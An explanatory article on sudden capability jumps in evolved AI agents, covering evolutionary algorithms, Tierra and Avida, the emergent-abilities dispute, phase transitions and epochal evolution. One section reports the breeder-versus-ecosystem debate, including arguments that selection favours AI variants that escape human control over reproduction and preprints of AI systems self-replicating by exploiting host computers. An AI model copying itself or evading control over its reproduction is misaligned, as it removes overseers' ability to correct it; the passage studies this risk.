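# Sudden Capability Jumps in Evolved AI Agents: Whether They Occur and How to Observe Them

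## How AI agents are evolved

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information about a task or its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Examples include the controller of a simulated walking robot and a language model that edits files and runs commands for a user. Most agents get their abilities from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a single neural network a little at a time. Evolution instead starts with a population of agents. Some process copies the agents with small changes, those that perform better leave more copies, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of rounds.

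The idea of evolution in a computer is about as old as the digital computer. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) traces it to John von Neumann's theoretical work and Nils Aall Barricelli's experiments. It also argues that evolution should work outside biology, because Darwin's argument seems to apply to any system whose members vary, reproduce at different rates and pass on their characteristics. Lists of numbers in a computer's memory can meet these conditions, as DNA does.

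### One generation, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an experimenter evolves four simulated walkers. Three numbers control each walker's stride, rhythm and lean. The experimenter runs each walker for ten seconds, discards the two that covered the least distance, and makes two copies of each of the others. Each copy gets a random change to one of its three numbers.

| Walker | Parent | Stride, rhythm, lean | Distance | Copies it leaves |
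|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 2 m | 0 |
| B | – | 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 | 3 m | 0 |
| C | – | 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 | 5 m | 2 |
| D | – | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 6 m | 2 |
| C1 | C | 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 | 4 m | 0 |
| C2 | C | 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 | 5 m | 0 |
| D1 | D | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 6 m | 2 |
| D2 | D | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 9 m | 2 |

The three numbers are the walker's genotype, the description that its offspring inherit. Its phenotype is what it does when run, in this case its gait. Fitness is the quantity that determines how many copies an agent leaves, and here the experimenter has chosen distance. A variation operator is whatever turns a parent into a changed offspring, such as the random change to one number. One round of testing, selecting and copying is a generation, and an agent's lineage is its chain of ancestors (D, then D2). After two generations C has no surviving descendants, and every walker in the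 third will have D as an ancestor.

Selection multiplies the better walkers already in the population, while variation produces new genotypes. Exact copying would have raised the average distance from 4 to 5.5 metres, but the best distance would have stayed at 6 metres. The 9-metre walker required a change to a number in its genotype. None of the other changes increased the distance walked. C1 walks worse than its parent, while C2 and D1 have new genotypes but walk as far as their parents.

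Real experiments run the same loop at a larger scale, and sometimes the agents carry out parts of it themselves. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 neural networks for 6,000 generations. They trained each network both to copy its own genotype and to classify inputs. A network's classification score determined its fertility, and its copying errors supplied the mutations. The mutation rate therefore depended on how well a network copied and evolved over the generations, whereas in most models the programmer fixes it.

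### Weights, self-copying programs, and the code around a language model

Researchers now evolve three different things that they call agents. In machine learning, the oldest of these practices is to evolve the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. An evolutionary algorithm treats the full list of weights as a genotype. *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy* describes the usual methods as sampling new candidates based on the population's genotypes and fitness scores. An offspring produced this way may have no single parent, which makes its lineage harder to trace than those in the table above.

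Avida, the most widely used software platform for experiments with self-copying programs, holds a population of short programs in a simulated computer. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains the copying step. A program writes its instructions one at a time into a new stretch of memory, occasionally writing a wrong one drawn at random from the full set of possible instructions. Some instructions are necessary for copying, so a program that loses them leaves no descendants. Others perform arithmetic on numbers from the environment. Memory and processor time are limited, and according to *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*, the fittest genotype in the basic case is the one that replicates faster.

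In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Thomas Ray called ordinary machine languages "brittle" because so few of the possible programs work that nearly any random mutation breaks one that does. He therefore designed a language of only 32 instructions, meant to tolerate random change better, for the self-copying programs of his simulated world, Tierra.

A language model can serve as the variation operator by reading a program and proposing an edit that has some prospect of running. The genotype is then usually the material around the model, while the model's own weights may stay fixed. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists what such an agent can pass on: prompts, stored memories, tools, code, policies and adapters (small sets of additional weights that modify a model). Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, two systems that The Brighter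 Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions, evolve the wording of instructions. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) places AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that modifies its own code, in the same general family.

An agent that rewrites its own prompt during a task is learning. Evolution begins when copies of the agent inherit the rewritten prompt and some copies leave more descendants than others. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired improvements Lamarckian, and although it is rare in animals, it is easy to implement in software.

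Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to compare how fast populations adapt under three kinds of evolution. In the Darwinian case, each individual's behaviour stays fixed for life, and the population improves only as individuals that already behave well become more common. This can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at the start. In the Lamarckian case, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In what they call agent-directed evolution, each individual also generates several variants of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best. When learning is effective enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest.

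In the model, generating more variants always helps, but with diminishing returns. On the easiest problems the gain grows roughly as 2 log *n*, where *n* is the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On harder problems the gain approaches a ceiling. These are theorems about individuals that choose between two actions, and it is unclear how far they apply to working AI systems. They also describe faster improvement, which can still be smooth.

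### A test, or survival alone

The walkers were produced by directed evolution, in which an experimenter chose to reward distance. Evolution can also run without anyone scoring the agents, and the fit ones are then simply those that persist and get copied. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the practical differences. Evolutionary algorithms select centrally, at synchronised moments, and keep the population size constant. Self-copying programs reproduce whenever they finish a copy, their numbers rise and fall, and sometimes the whole population dies out. They therefore have no shared generations by which to measure time, so anyone who calls a change in such a system sudden needs to state the unit of time they are using.

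A walker scored on distance gets the same score for covering six metres however the other walkers perform. *Creativity in Evolution* observes that when survival decides, an individual's fitness instead depends on the rest of the population and changes as others are born and die. Ray concluded that selection to criteria fixed in advance "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the organisms cannot invent new ways of being fit. Parasites he had not designed arose among his own programs, which gives his claim some support, but results from one system are far from enough to establish that such selection can "never" be as creative.

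Lo and Zhao's model gives a small numerical example of how far a score and survival can diverge. In each generation the environment takes one of two states, at random, and the state is the same for everyone. Action *a* succeeds with probability *p* and action *b* succeeds otherwise. Individuals that chose the successful action leave *m* offspring and the rest leave none. If a fraction *f* of a large family chooses *a*, its expected logarithmic growth per generation is

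log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is greatest when *f* equals *p*. Now let *p* be 0.8 and *m* be 2. An experimenter who scored families by the average share of members that succeed would prefer the family that always chooses *a*, with 80%, over a family that splits its choices 80 to 20, with 68%. Under survival alone, the family that always chooses *a* disappears the first time *b* succeeds, and its chance of lasting twenty generations is about 1%. The mixed family grows by about 21% per generation over the long run.

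Directed evolution has the opposite problem, because its fitness is easy to measure but may be the wrong quantity. Lo and Zhao extended their model to an agent whose evaluator has an incorrect target. In this model, measured performance keeps improving while behaviour converges on the wrong goal, and generating more variants only speeds up this convergence. A rising score in a directed experiment therefore does not by itself show that the underlying ability has grown. To find out whether it has, the experimenter needs a held-out test that played no part in selection.

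Many systems fall between the two kinds, because who does the copying and who sets the criterion can vary independently. Shvartzman and Ram's networks copied themselves, but the researchers chose the test that determined their fertility. Avida's programs also copy themselves, and experimenters commonly reward them for performing logic tasks.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, applies this distinction to present-day AI. In it, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They describe two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle.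 In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes.

Müller and colleagues argue that ecosystems of self-copying entities reliably produce cheating and parasitism, even when the entities are very simple, and Tierra is one of their examples. Breeding is safer, but it may not stay that way. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits that don't affect whether humans can control the animals' reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which does. Any imperfect control over reproduction will also most strongly favour the variants that get around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. None of this requires human-level intelligence, since even the rabies virus, which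 has no intelligence, changes the behaviour of mammals. Müller and colleagues would therefore restrict replication and have developers treat variants of a model as genetic material.

The paper is a Perspective, the journal's format for argued opinion, and draws its support from biology and earlier digital evolution. It reports no new experiment in which modern agents evolved out of control. According to The Brighter Side of News, it also concedes that open-ended self-improvement so far takes place in sandboxes (closed test environments), that humans still provide the maintenance AI systems need, and that known agents cannot fully replicate themselves. In July, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) slightly qualified this last point. It cites two preprints in which AI systems replicated themselves, in one case by exploiting vulnerabilities in host computers, and adds that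 this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". That is right on the definitions above, because copying meets only one of Darwin's conditions. The copies would still have to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how many further copies they leave.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whom they were replying to, accepts most of the framework. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he says that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem resembles one he and Simon Friederich had already drawn between domestication and blind evolution. He also agrees that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. But he argues that at present people with foresight choose which systems to keep, and they can choose docile ones, so selection need not favour selfish traits even in a ruthless market.

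Müller and colleagues answer that breeders of complex AI will only ever be able to judge the phenotype. Developers see how an agent behaves in tests, which may not reveal a rare catastrophic failure. The arithmetic supports this narrow point, since 10,000 independent trials have a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million trials. Both sides rely on judgement about how near the ecosystem scenario is. Rana and Singh complain that the two scenarios have no measurable boundary and propose checking a deployed system for five properties: autonomous copying, inheritance, variation, selection pressure, and access to outside resources such as cloud computers.

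Müller and colleagues also suggest that evolvable AI could amount to a new "major transition" in evolution, a term that is easy to confuse with a sudden gain in ability. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes major transitions as changes to the units of evolution. An agent could therefore double its score overnight without a major transition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight major transitions in nearly four billion years of life. It says that current AI shows similar trends, such as growing complexity and agents that work in teams, but that ordinary evolution produces them too.

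### Performance, system and complexity

Claims about sudden change in evolved agents run together three questions, and the evidence for each is different.

A jump in measured performance is a rapid change in a number, which may not reflect an equally sudden change in behaviour. If the experimenter had recorded only whether each walker passed an 8-metre line, the best walker would have gone from fail to pass in one generation, but an improvement of 20 centimetres across that line would have produced the same record. Averages can also mislead. In Lo and Zhao's model, with the figures used earlier, suppose that one individual in a thousand belongs to the family that splits its choices 80 to 20 and the rest split theirs evenly. The better family typically needs about 36 generations to make up half the population. The average improves fastest around then, long after the better behaviour first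 appeared, even though no family has changed its behaviour.

The underlying system changes abruptly when there is a sudden change in how the agents work or how they affect one another. For example, when parasites first appear among self-copying programs, the population gains a new way of reproducing, whether or not anyone is scoring the programs. A score can also jump while the agents work much as they did before.

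Another question is whether complexity keeps growing after a jump. A population can make one dramatic gain and then stop, or it can grow more complex for a very long time without any single step that stands out. Experimenters can't distinguish these cases if they stop recording soon after a jump, so they need much longer runs than for the other two questions. They also need to fix their measure of complexity beforehand.

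## What counts as a sudden jump or a phase transition

A capability jump is a gain on a stated measure that is far larger than the previous trend predicts, with time counted in a stated unit such as generations. Whether a gain counts as a jump can depend on the choice of measure, time unit or trend. For example, the walkers were scored on distance, but the energy they used per metre might have fallen smoothly over the same generations.

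Researchers can plot progress against generations, evaluations (the number of agents tested so far) or computing time. If an experimenter moves to a faster computer and tests 400 walkers per generation instead of 4, progress per generation will probably speed up sharply, because each generation now contains a hundred times as many attempts. A plot of the same results against evaluations may show no change of pace. Self-copying programs lack shared generations, so researchers might instead plot their progress against the number of instructions the simulated computer has executed.

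### Generations of progress gained at once

AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI development, examined 38 historical trends, such as ship size and bridge span, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It expressed each gain as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce it, minus the years that had actually passed. In the worked example in the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity that has been growing by 2 units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years.

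AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable. Ten events produced large, robust jumps in at least one trend. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these results overstate how common jumps are. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump of ten years or more.

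The same calculation works in generations:

jump = (gain ÷ previous gain per generation) − generations since the last data point.

If the best walker's distance rises steadily from 4 to 6 metres over 100 generations, the trend is 0.02 metres per generation. If the best walker in the next generation then walks 9 metres, the 3-metre gain would have taken 150 generations at that rate. It took one, so the jump is 149 generations.

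Now suppose that the best distance stays at 6 metres for 500 generations before the 9-metre walker appears. An experimenter who logs only new records has a last data point at generation 100 and a trend of 0.02 metres per generation. The gain is still worth 150 generations of progress at that rate, but 501 have passed, so there is no jump. An experimenter who logs every generation and averages over the whole run gets a trend of 0.0033 metres per generation and a jump of 899 generations. A trend taken from the flat stretch alone is zero, which makes the jump infinite. AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed time so that a century of standstill followed by a century's worth of progress doesn't count as a jump. Evolving populations often stall for long periods, known as epochs, so this choice matters a great deal for them.

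The size of a jump also depends on the trend used to measure it. According to AI Impacts, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend fitted to the same history. The thresholds of 10 and 100 years also have no natural equivalent in generations. An experimenter therefore needs to choose the trend and the threshold before the run, because afterwards they could usually find a combination that makes a gain look large.

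### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose an agent must complete ten steps to finish a task, each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and the test gives no partial credit. The agent's chance of finishing is then the per-step probability raised to the tenth power.

| Success per step | Average number of steps completed correctly | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
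| 0.7 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

Raising the per-step success rate from 0.5 to 0.7 barely changes the task score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32 percentage points. A small test exaggerates this contrast. An agent with a per-step success rate of 0.5 has a 91% chance of failing all of 100 tasks, so it will usually score zero and appear to have no ability.

The task score is a reasonable measure, because someone who needs all ten steps done gets little from an agent that completes seven. But a sudden rise in the score can come from gradual improvement, as with the 8-metre line for the walkers.

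In directed evolution, the score also determines which agents reproduce. Agents with per-step success rates of 0.4 and 0.5 would usually both score zero on 100 tasks, so selection could not favour the better one. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore stall evolution, as well as hide progress that is taking place.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued at length about this effect in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

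Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact-match scoring might hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, larger models had better cross-entropy loss, a continuous measure of how much probability a model gives to the right answer, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete because sudden gains also appeared on classification tasks that have no intermediate steps.

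In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that most of the jumps result from how answers are scored. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models when they counted only fully correct answers, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong symbols in the same answers. On a larger test set, even the small models got more answers fully right than expected by chance.

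Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable score.

This was strong evidence against many of the reported jumps, but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability a model gave to the correct answer and the squared error of its probabilities. Both measures are continuous, but they still began to improve only after the model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting text) had fallen below a threshold.

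*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail score but gradually under a finer one. Under the definition used here, performance has jumped on the pass-or-fail score and not on the finer one, and there is no need to choose between them. The finer score is not always better. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that a score also has to reflect whether the model has mastered the task.

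### What repeated training runs added

Most of the plots in this dispute showed one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained the same network many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its starting weights and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they taught small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each network size.

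At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the network could handle the longer numbers. The share of seeds that produced a successful network rose gradually with size. Someone who trained a single network at each size could therefore see either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seed. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

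One change with size was abrupt. When the researchers varied depth, highly successful networks first appeared at three layers, although most seeds succeeded only in larger networks. An ability may require a minimum size, but a plot with one network per size will probably show the wrong minimum.

Because training large language models hundreds of times was too expensive, Zhao and colleagues randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of a half-billion-parameter model, then retrained it with 80 random seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. This gap mostly reflected whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Retraining a partly reset model also only approximates training one from scratch.

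In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined complete training runs of Pythia language models in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten copies trained from different random seeds. All copies of the two largest models learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some copies of smaller models never did. The training step at which a copy learned the task varied widely between seeds, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

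Within a single training run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns, which determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier word, from the later version into 16 components of the earlier one. The earlier version then recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence that something in the model had changed along with the score. For most of the 143,000-step run, the saved versions were about 1,000 steps apart, so "abrupt" here means within about 1,000 steps. The researchers tested one prompt at a time because the ability appeared at slightly different steps for different prompts, and an average over many prompts would have looked smoother.

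Two evolutionary runs with the same settings but different random seeds will produce different mutations, and an ability may appear in one thousands of generations before the other. A jump in one run shows that the ability can arise suddenly, but many runs are needed to show whether the probability of having it by a given generation also rises suddenly.

### Takeover

A takeover is the spread of a new variant from one individual to most of the population, and it can make the average rise quickly, as in Lo and Zhao's model. In the simplest case, the ratio of individuals with the variant to individuals without it grows by a factor of e^s per generation, where s is the variant's advantage in fitness. This is logistic growth. Going from 10% of the population to 90% takes the ratio from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, and therefore lasts

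ln 81 / s ≈ 4.4 / s generations,

or 44 generations if s is 0.1.

In a population of 1,000, a single copy with this advantage needs about 47 generations to reach 10% of the population, if it isn't lost by chance while rare. By then it has raised average fitness by only 1%. Over the next 44 generations it adds another 8%. On a plot covering 6,000 generations, the length of Shvartzman and Ram's experiment, those 44 would take up less than 1% of the width and look like a vertical step, even though the variant is only 10% fitter than its competitors.

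Takeover can also make a sudden change look gradual. If one mutation doubles an agent's ability, the population's average still rises gradually as that agent's descendants replace the others. If the plot instead shows the performance of the most common genotype, the line jumps when the new variant overtakes the old one, however slowly it has been gaining. An experimenter can separate the origin of an ability from its spread by recording both the best individual's performance and the variant's share of the population.

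### Phase transitions in physics

Physicists define a phase transition by how an order parameter responds to a control parameter. The control parameter is a condition that varies, such as temperature, and the order parameter is a measured quantity whose behaviour changes at a critical value of the control parameter. When iron is heated, for example, its magnetisation shrinks until it reaches zero at about 770 °C and stays there. This transition is continuous because the magnetisation reaches zero without a jump. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as when water boils at normal pressure and its density drops by a factor of more than a thousand. The two phases can also coexist at a first-order transition, as water and steam do in a kettle.

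A phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, because random fluctuations blur it in a small one. Researchers can therefore check for a phase transition by repeating the measurement in larger and larger systems. If there is one, the change will become sharper and settle around a definite critical value, whereas a merely steep curve will keep its width.

People who study neural networks often use the term more loosely. Wei and colleagues applied it to any dramatic change that people would not have expected from looking at smaller systems, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it for qualitative shifts that need not be discontinuous. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study in which Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models. All the models with more than one layer abruptly improved at using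 earlier parts of a text after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) claims more than a loose resemblance to a phase transition. It found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted together during training. This makes a scoring artefact unlikely, but it doesn't show that the shift would sharpen in larger systems. Sharpening is harder to test in plots of ability against model size, because size is already the control parameter, so some other quantity would have to grow.

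*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that anyone who claims emergence should name the sequence of models and the quantity observed. Without this information, it is impossible to tell whether a sudden rise comes from the score, the limited size of the system or a new mechanism inside the model. The same requirement is reasonable for evolved agents.

### The error threshold

Evolutionary theory has at least one transition that meets the physicists' definition, and it concerns the loss of a good genotype. Imagine a very large population in which one genotype, the master sequence, leaves σ times as many offspring as any other. It has L sites, and each site is miscopied with probability μ. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − μ)^L, so the master sequence leaves σ(1 − μ)^L exact copies of itself for every offspring of a competitor. It persists only while

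σ(1 − μ)^L > 1.

If σ is 10 and L is 100, the critical mutation rate is 1 − 10^(−1/100), or about 0.023. This result leaves out the rare mutations that recreate the master sequence from its mutants. With the same simplification, its share of the population settles at

x = (σ(1 − μ)^L − 1) / (σ − 1).

The master sequence's share of the population is 30% at a mutation rate of 0.01 and 4% at 0.02, and it reaches zero at a threshold of 0.023. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) calls the range below the threshold the quasispecies phase, in which the master sequence survives among its mutants. It calls the range above the threshold the drift phase, in which the population changes at random and loses its inherited information.

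The mutation rate is the control parameter, and more than one quantity can serve as the order parameter. The master sequence's share of the population falls to zero without a jump, which looks like a continuous transition. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* also considers the overlap, which measures how closely a randomly chosen member of the population resembles the master sequence. For very long genotypes, the overlap stays at 1 below the error threshold and drops to 0 at the threshold. *Error threshold in simple landscapes* shows that researchers had disagreed about whether the transition was continuous or first-order because they had looked at different quantities. The transition is first-order when the overlap is the order parameter.

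The transition also sharpens with size, here the length L of the genotype. If each site has two possible values and a population is spread evenly over all genotypes, the master sequence would make up about 1 in 1,000 of the population for 10 sites and about 1 in 10^30 for 100 sites. The transition becomes exact as L goes to infinity while the expected number of mutations per genotype stays finite. The critical value of that number is then ln σ, or 2.3 in the example. In a related model with four possible values per site, *Four-state quantum chain as a model of sequence evolution* found that the critical mutation rate quickly approaches its limit as the sequences get longer.

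Real populations need not behave like this. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) gives an example in which the effects of mutations add up and the best genotypes decline gradually as the mutation rate rises. According to *Radial Domany-Kinzel Models with Mutation and Selection* (2012), random fluctuations in numbers destroy the sharp transition in a finite, well-mixed population. An experiment with a few hundred agents can therefore show only a blurred transition. The kind of transition may also depend on how the agents interact. *Second-Order Catalytic Quasispecies Yields First-Order Phase Transition* (2009) reports discontinuous transitions in models with recombination and other interactions between genotypes, but continuous ones in simpler models.

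A population could also cross the threshold in the other direction. The longest genotype that can persist has about ln σ / μ sites, so a lower mutation rate allows longer genotypes. If the mutation rate itself evolves, as it did in Shvartzman and Ram's networks, a slow fall in the rate could suddenly allow a population to keep a complex genotype that it had been losing. This would be a phase transition that increased ability, but the population would still have to reach the genotype through selection.

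### Did Tierra's programs learn through phase transitions?

Adami (1995), in *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, claimed that sudden jumps do occur. He gave Tierra's self-copying programs extra processor time for reading in numbers and writing out a result, more for echoing the numbers they had read, and still more for adding two of them. A typical population had about 800 programs of 80 instructions each. Adami measured time in millions of executed instructions, with roughly three generations per million.

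In the run Adami describes in most detail, fitness rose in steps. At 80 million instructions, a shortcut in the copying procedure roughly doubled it. Programs that echoed became dominant at 340 million, and programs that added at 453 million. In a run with half the mutation rate, fitness stayed low until about 1,900 million instructions, and then the population evolved the ability to add almost at once. Adami called the steps "most likely first-order phase transitions" because old and new types of program coexisted during each step. He left the detailed statistical mechanics to a later paper.

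These are good candidates for capability jumps, but the evidence doesn't establish a phase transition in the strict sense. The mutation rate and the memory available to the programs stayed fixed during a run, so fitness changed over time without any control parameter passing through a critical value. Old and new variants also coexist in every takeover, including the smooth logistic one, so their coexistence isn't specific evidence of a first-order transition. Adami's stepped curve follows the program with the most living copies, which makes each step look steeper than the new program's actual spread through the population. He dated new abilities by when they became dominant, so they must have first appeared somewhat earlier.

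Adami did vary the mutation rate between runs, with ten runs at each of eight rates. His published learning times give these counts:

| Mutations per site per 100 million instructions | Runs that learned to add within 1,000 million instructions | Runs that learned to add before they were stopped | Runs in which the population died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
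| 1.33 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 1.67 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 2.22 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2.50 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The extinctions in the last column are the closest thing to a phase transition in the experiment. They went from none of ten runs to nine of ten as the mutation rate rose by half, and Adami derived a survival condition, similar to the error threshold, that accounts for this change. The chance of learning to add within a fixed time rose more gradually, until most populations went extinct. As with the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained, a single run could jump even though the probability of success changed smoothly. Ten runs per rate are too few to show the exact shape of either curve. All 80 runs also used the same amount of memory, so we can't tell whether the change from survival to extinction would be sharper in a larger population.

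Adami also expected step sizes to follow a power law, in which small steps are common, large ones are rare and no size is typical. He did not test this in the paper. If he is right, any minimum size for a jump will be partly arbitrary, because some steps will always fall just below it.

### Emergence and surprise

"Emergent" can mean that nobody expected a result or that nobody could have derived it without running the system. Philosophers call the second kind weak emergence, where a property of the whole system follows from the parts and their interactions, but only a step-by-step simulation can reveal it. Unlike surprise, which varies between observers and fades with experience, weak emergence doesn't depend on what anyone expected.

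Neither meaning requires a sudden change. The error threshold is abrupt, but a short formula predicts it, so it isn't weakly emergent. A walker's gait might improve by tiny steps over thousands of generations and still be impossible to predict without simulating every generation.

Tierra's programs came to splice in pieces of dead ones, and Adami calls this emergent because the system's designer had not anticipated it, so he is using the word to mean surprising. Wei and colleagues' definition is also closer to surprise, because it depends on what one can extrapolate from smaller models. A better forecasting method could make an ability stop being emergent in their sense without any change to the models.

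Adami's results contain a better candidate for weak emergence. Populations learned to add in 54 of 80 runs, so it is no longer surprising when one does, but how it will do so is much harder to predict. One program filled its ten-slot store of addresses with the same address while copying itself, so it went through its adding routine five times before starting again. Runs that differed only in their random seed seldom ended with similar programs, and Adami considered the sequence of intermediate stages impossible to predict. This supports the view that the route to addition is weakly emergent, though failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists.

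## Why evolving populations stall and then improve suddenly

Adami's Tierra populations sometimes stalled for a long time and then improved almost instantly. *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) calls this pattern epochal evolution. Average fitness stays roughly constant for a long period, called an epoch, until a short burst of improvement, called an innovation. The paper's examples include bacterial colonies, simulated RNA molecules and Adami's self-copying programs.

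The traditional explanation is that a population gets stuck on a local peak, where every nearby genotype is worse, until a rare mutant reaches a higher peak. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen think another mechanism is usually responsible. Many genotypes have the same fitness. Walkers C2 and D1, for example, had different genotypes from their parents but walked just as far. Single mutations connect such genotypes into large neutral sets.

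During an epoch, mutation keeps producing less fit individuals and selection removes them at about the same rate, so average fitness holds steady. The fittest individuals occupy a neutral set, a network of genotypes with equal fitness that are connected by mutations. They leave about the same number of copies wherever they are in the set, so their genotypes drift through it at random. Eventually one of them reaches a portal, a rare genotype that connects the set to one with higher fitness. Its descendants take over, average fitness settles at a higher level, and drift begins again in the new set.

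Genotypes therefore keep changing while fitness stays constant. Experimenters who save genotypes can use this to tell the two explanations apart. The most common genotype should stay the same throughout the stall if the population is stuck on a single peak, but should differ more and more from the one at the start of the epoch if the population is drifting through a neutral set.

### A run with 30-bit genotypes

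Crutchfield and van Nimwegen's example uses genotypes of 30 bits, divided into three blocks of ten. A block earns one point if all ten bits are correct and nothing otherwise, and a genotype's fitness is its total points. Researchers call this a Royal Road function. Each block has 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings, only one of which is correct, so the number of genotypes at each fitness level is easy to work out.

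| Fitness | Calculation | Number of genotypes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 × 1,023 | 3,069 |
| 1 | 3 × 1,023² | 3,139,587 |
| 0 | 1,023³ | 1,070,599,167 |

The 3,069 strings with fitness 2 form three separate neutral sets of 1,023 strings, one for each block that could be unfinished. A population with two finished blocks therefore drifts within one of these sets, where only ten strings are a single mutation away from the best string.

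The run starts with 250 random strings. In each generation, the program draws 250 parents in proportion to their fitness, copies them, and flips each bit with probability 0.005. At first every string has fitness 0, so selection has no effect and the population drifts. Around generation 20, one string completes a block, and its descendants quickly take over. A string with two correct blocks appears around generation 60, and the population settles at the new level by generation 70. The best string appears around generation 170, and the population settles for the last time around generation 200.

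The takeovers are about as fast as expected from the settings. A string with two correct blocks leaves twice as many copies as a string with one, but about 5% of those copies break the additional block. The ratio of the new type to the old therefore grows by a factor of 1.9 per generation, and a single copy among 250 needs about nine generations to reach half the population. For the third block, the ratio grows by a factor of only 1.43 per generation, so reaching half the population takes about 16 generations.

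Harmful mutations keep average fitness below the best fitness. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen give the average as f(1 − μ)^L, where f is the best fitness in the population, μ is the mutation rate per bit and L is the number of bits that must stay correct. With two finished blocks, the average is 2 × 0.995^20, or about 1.81.

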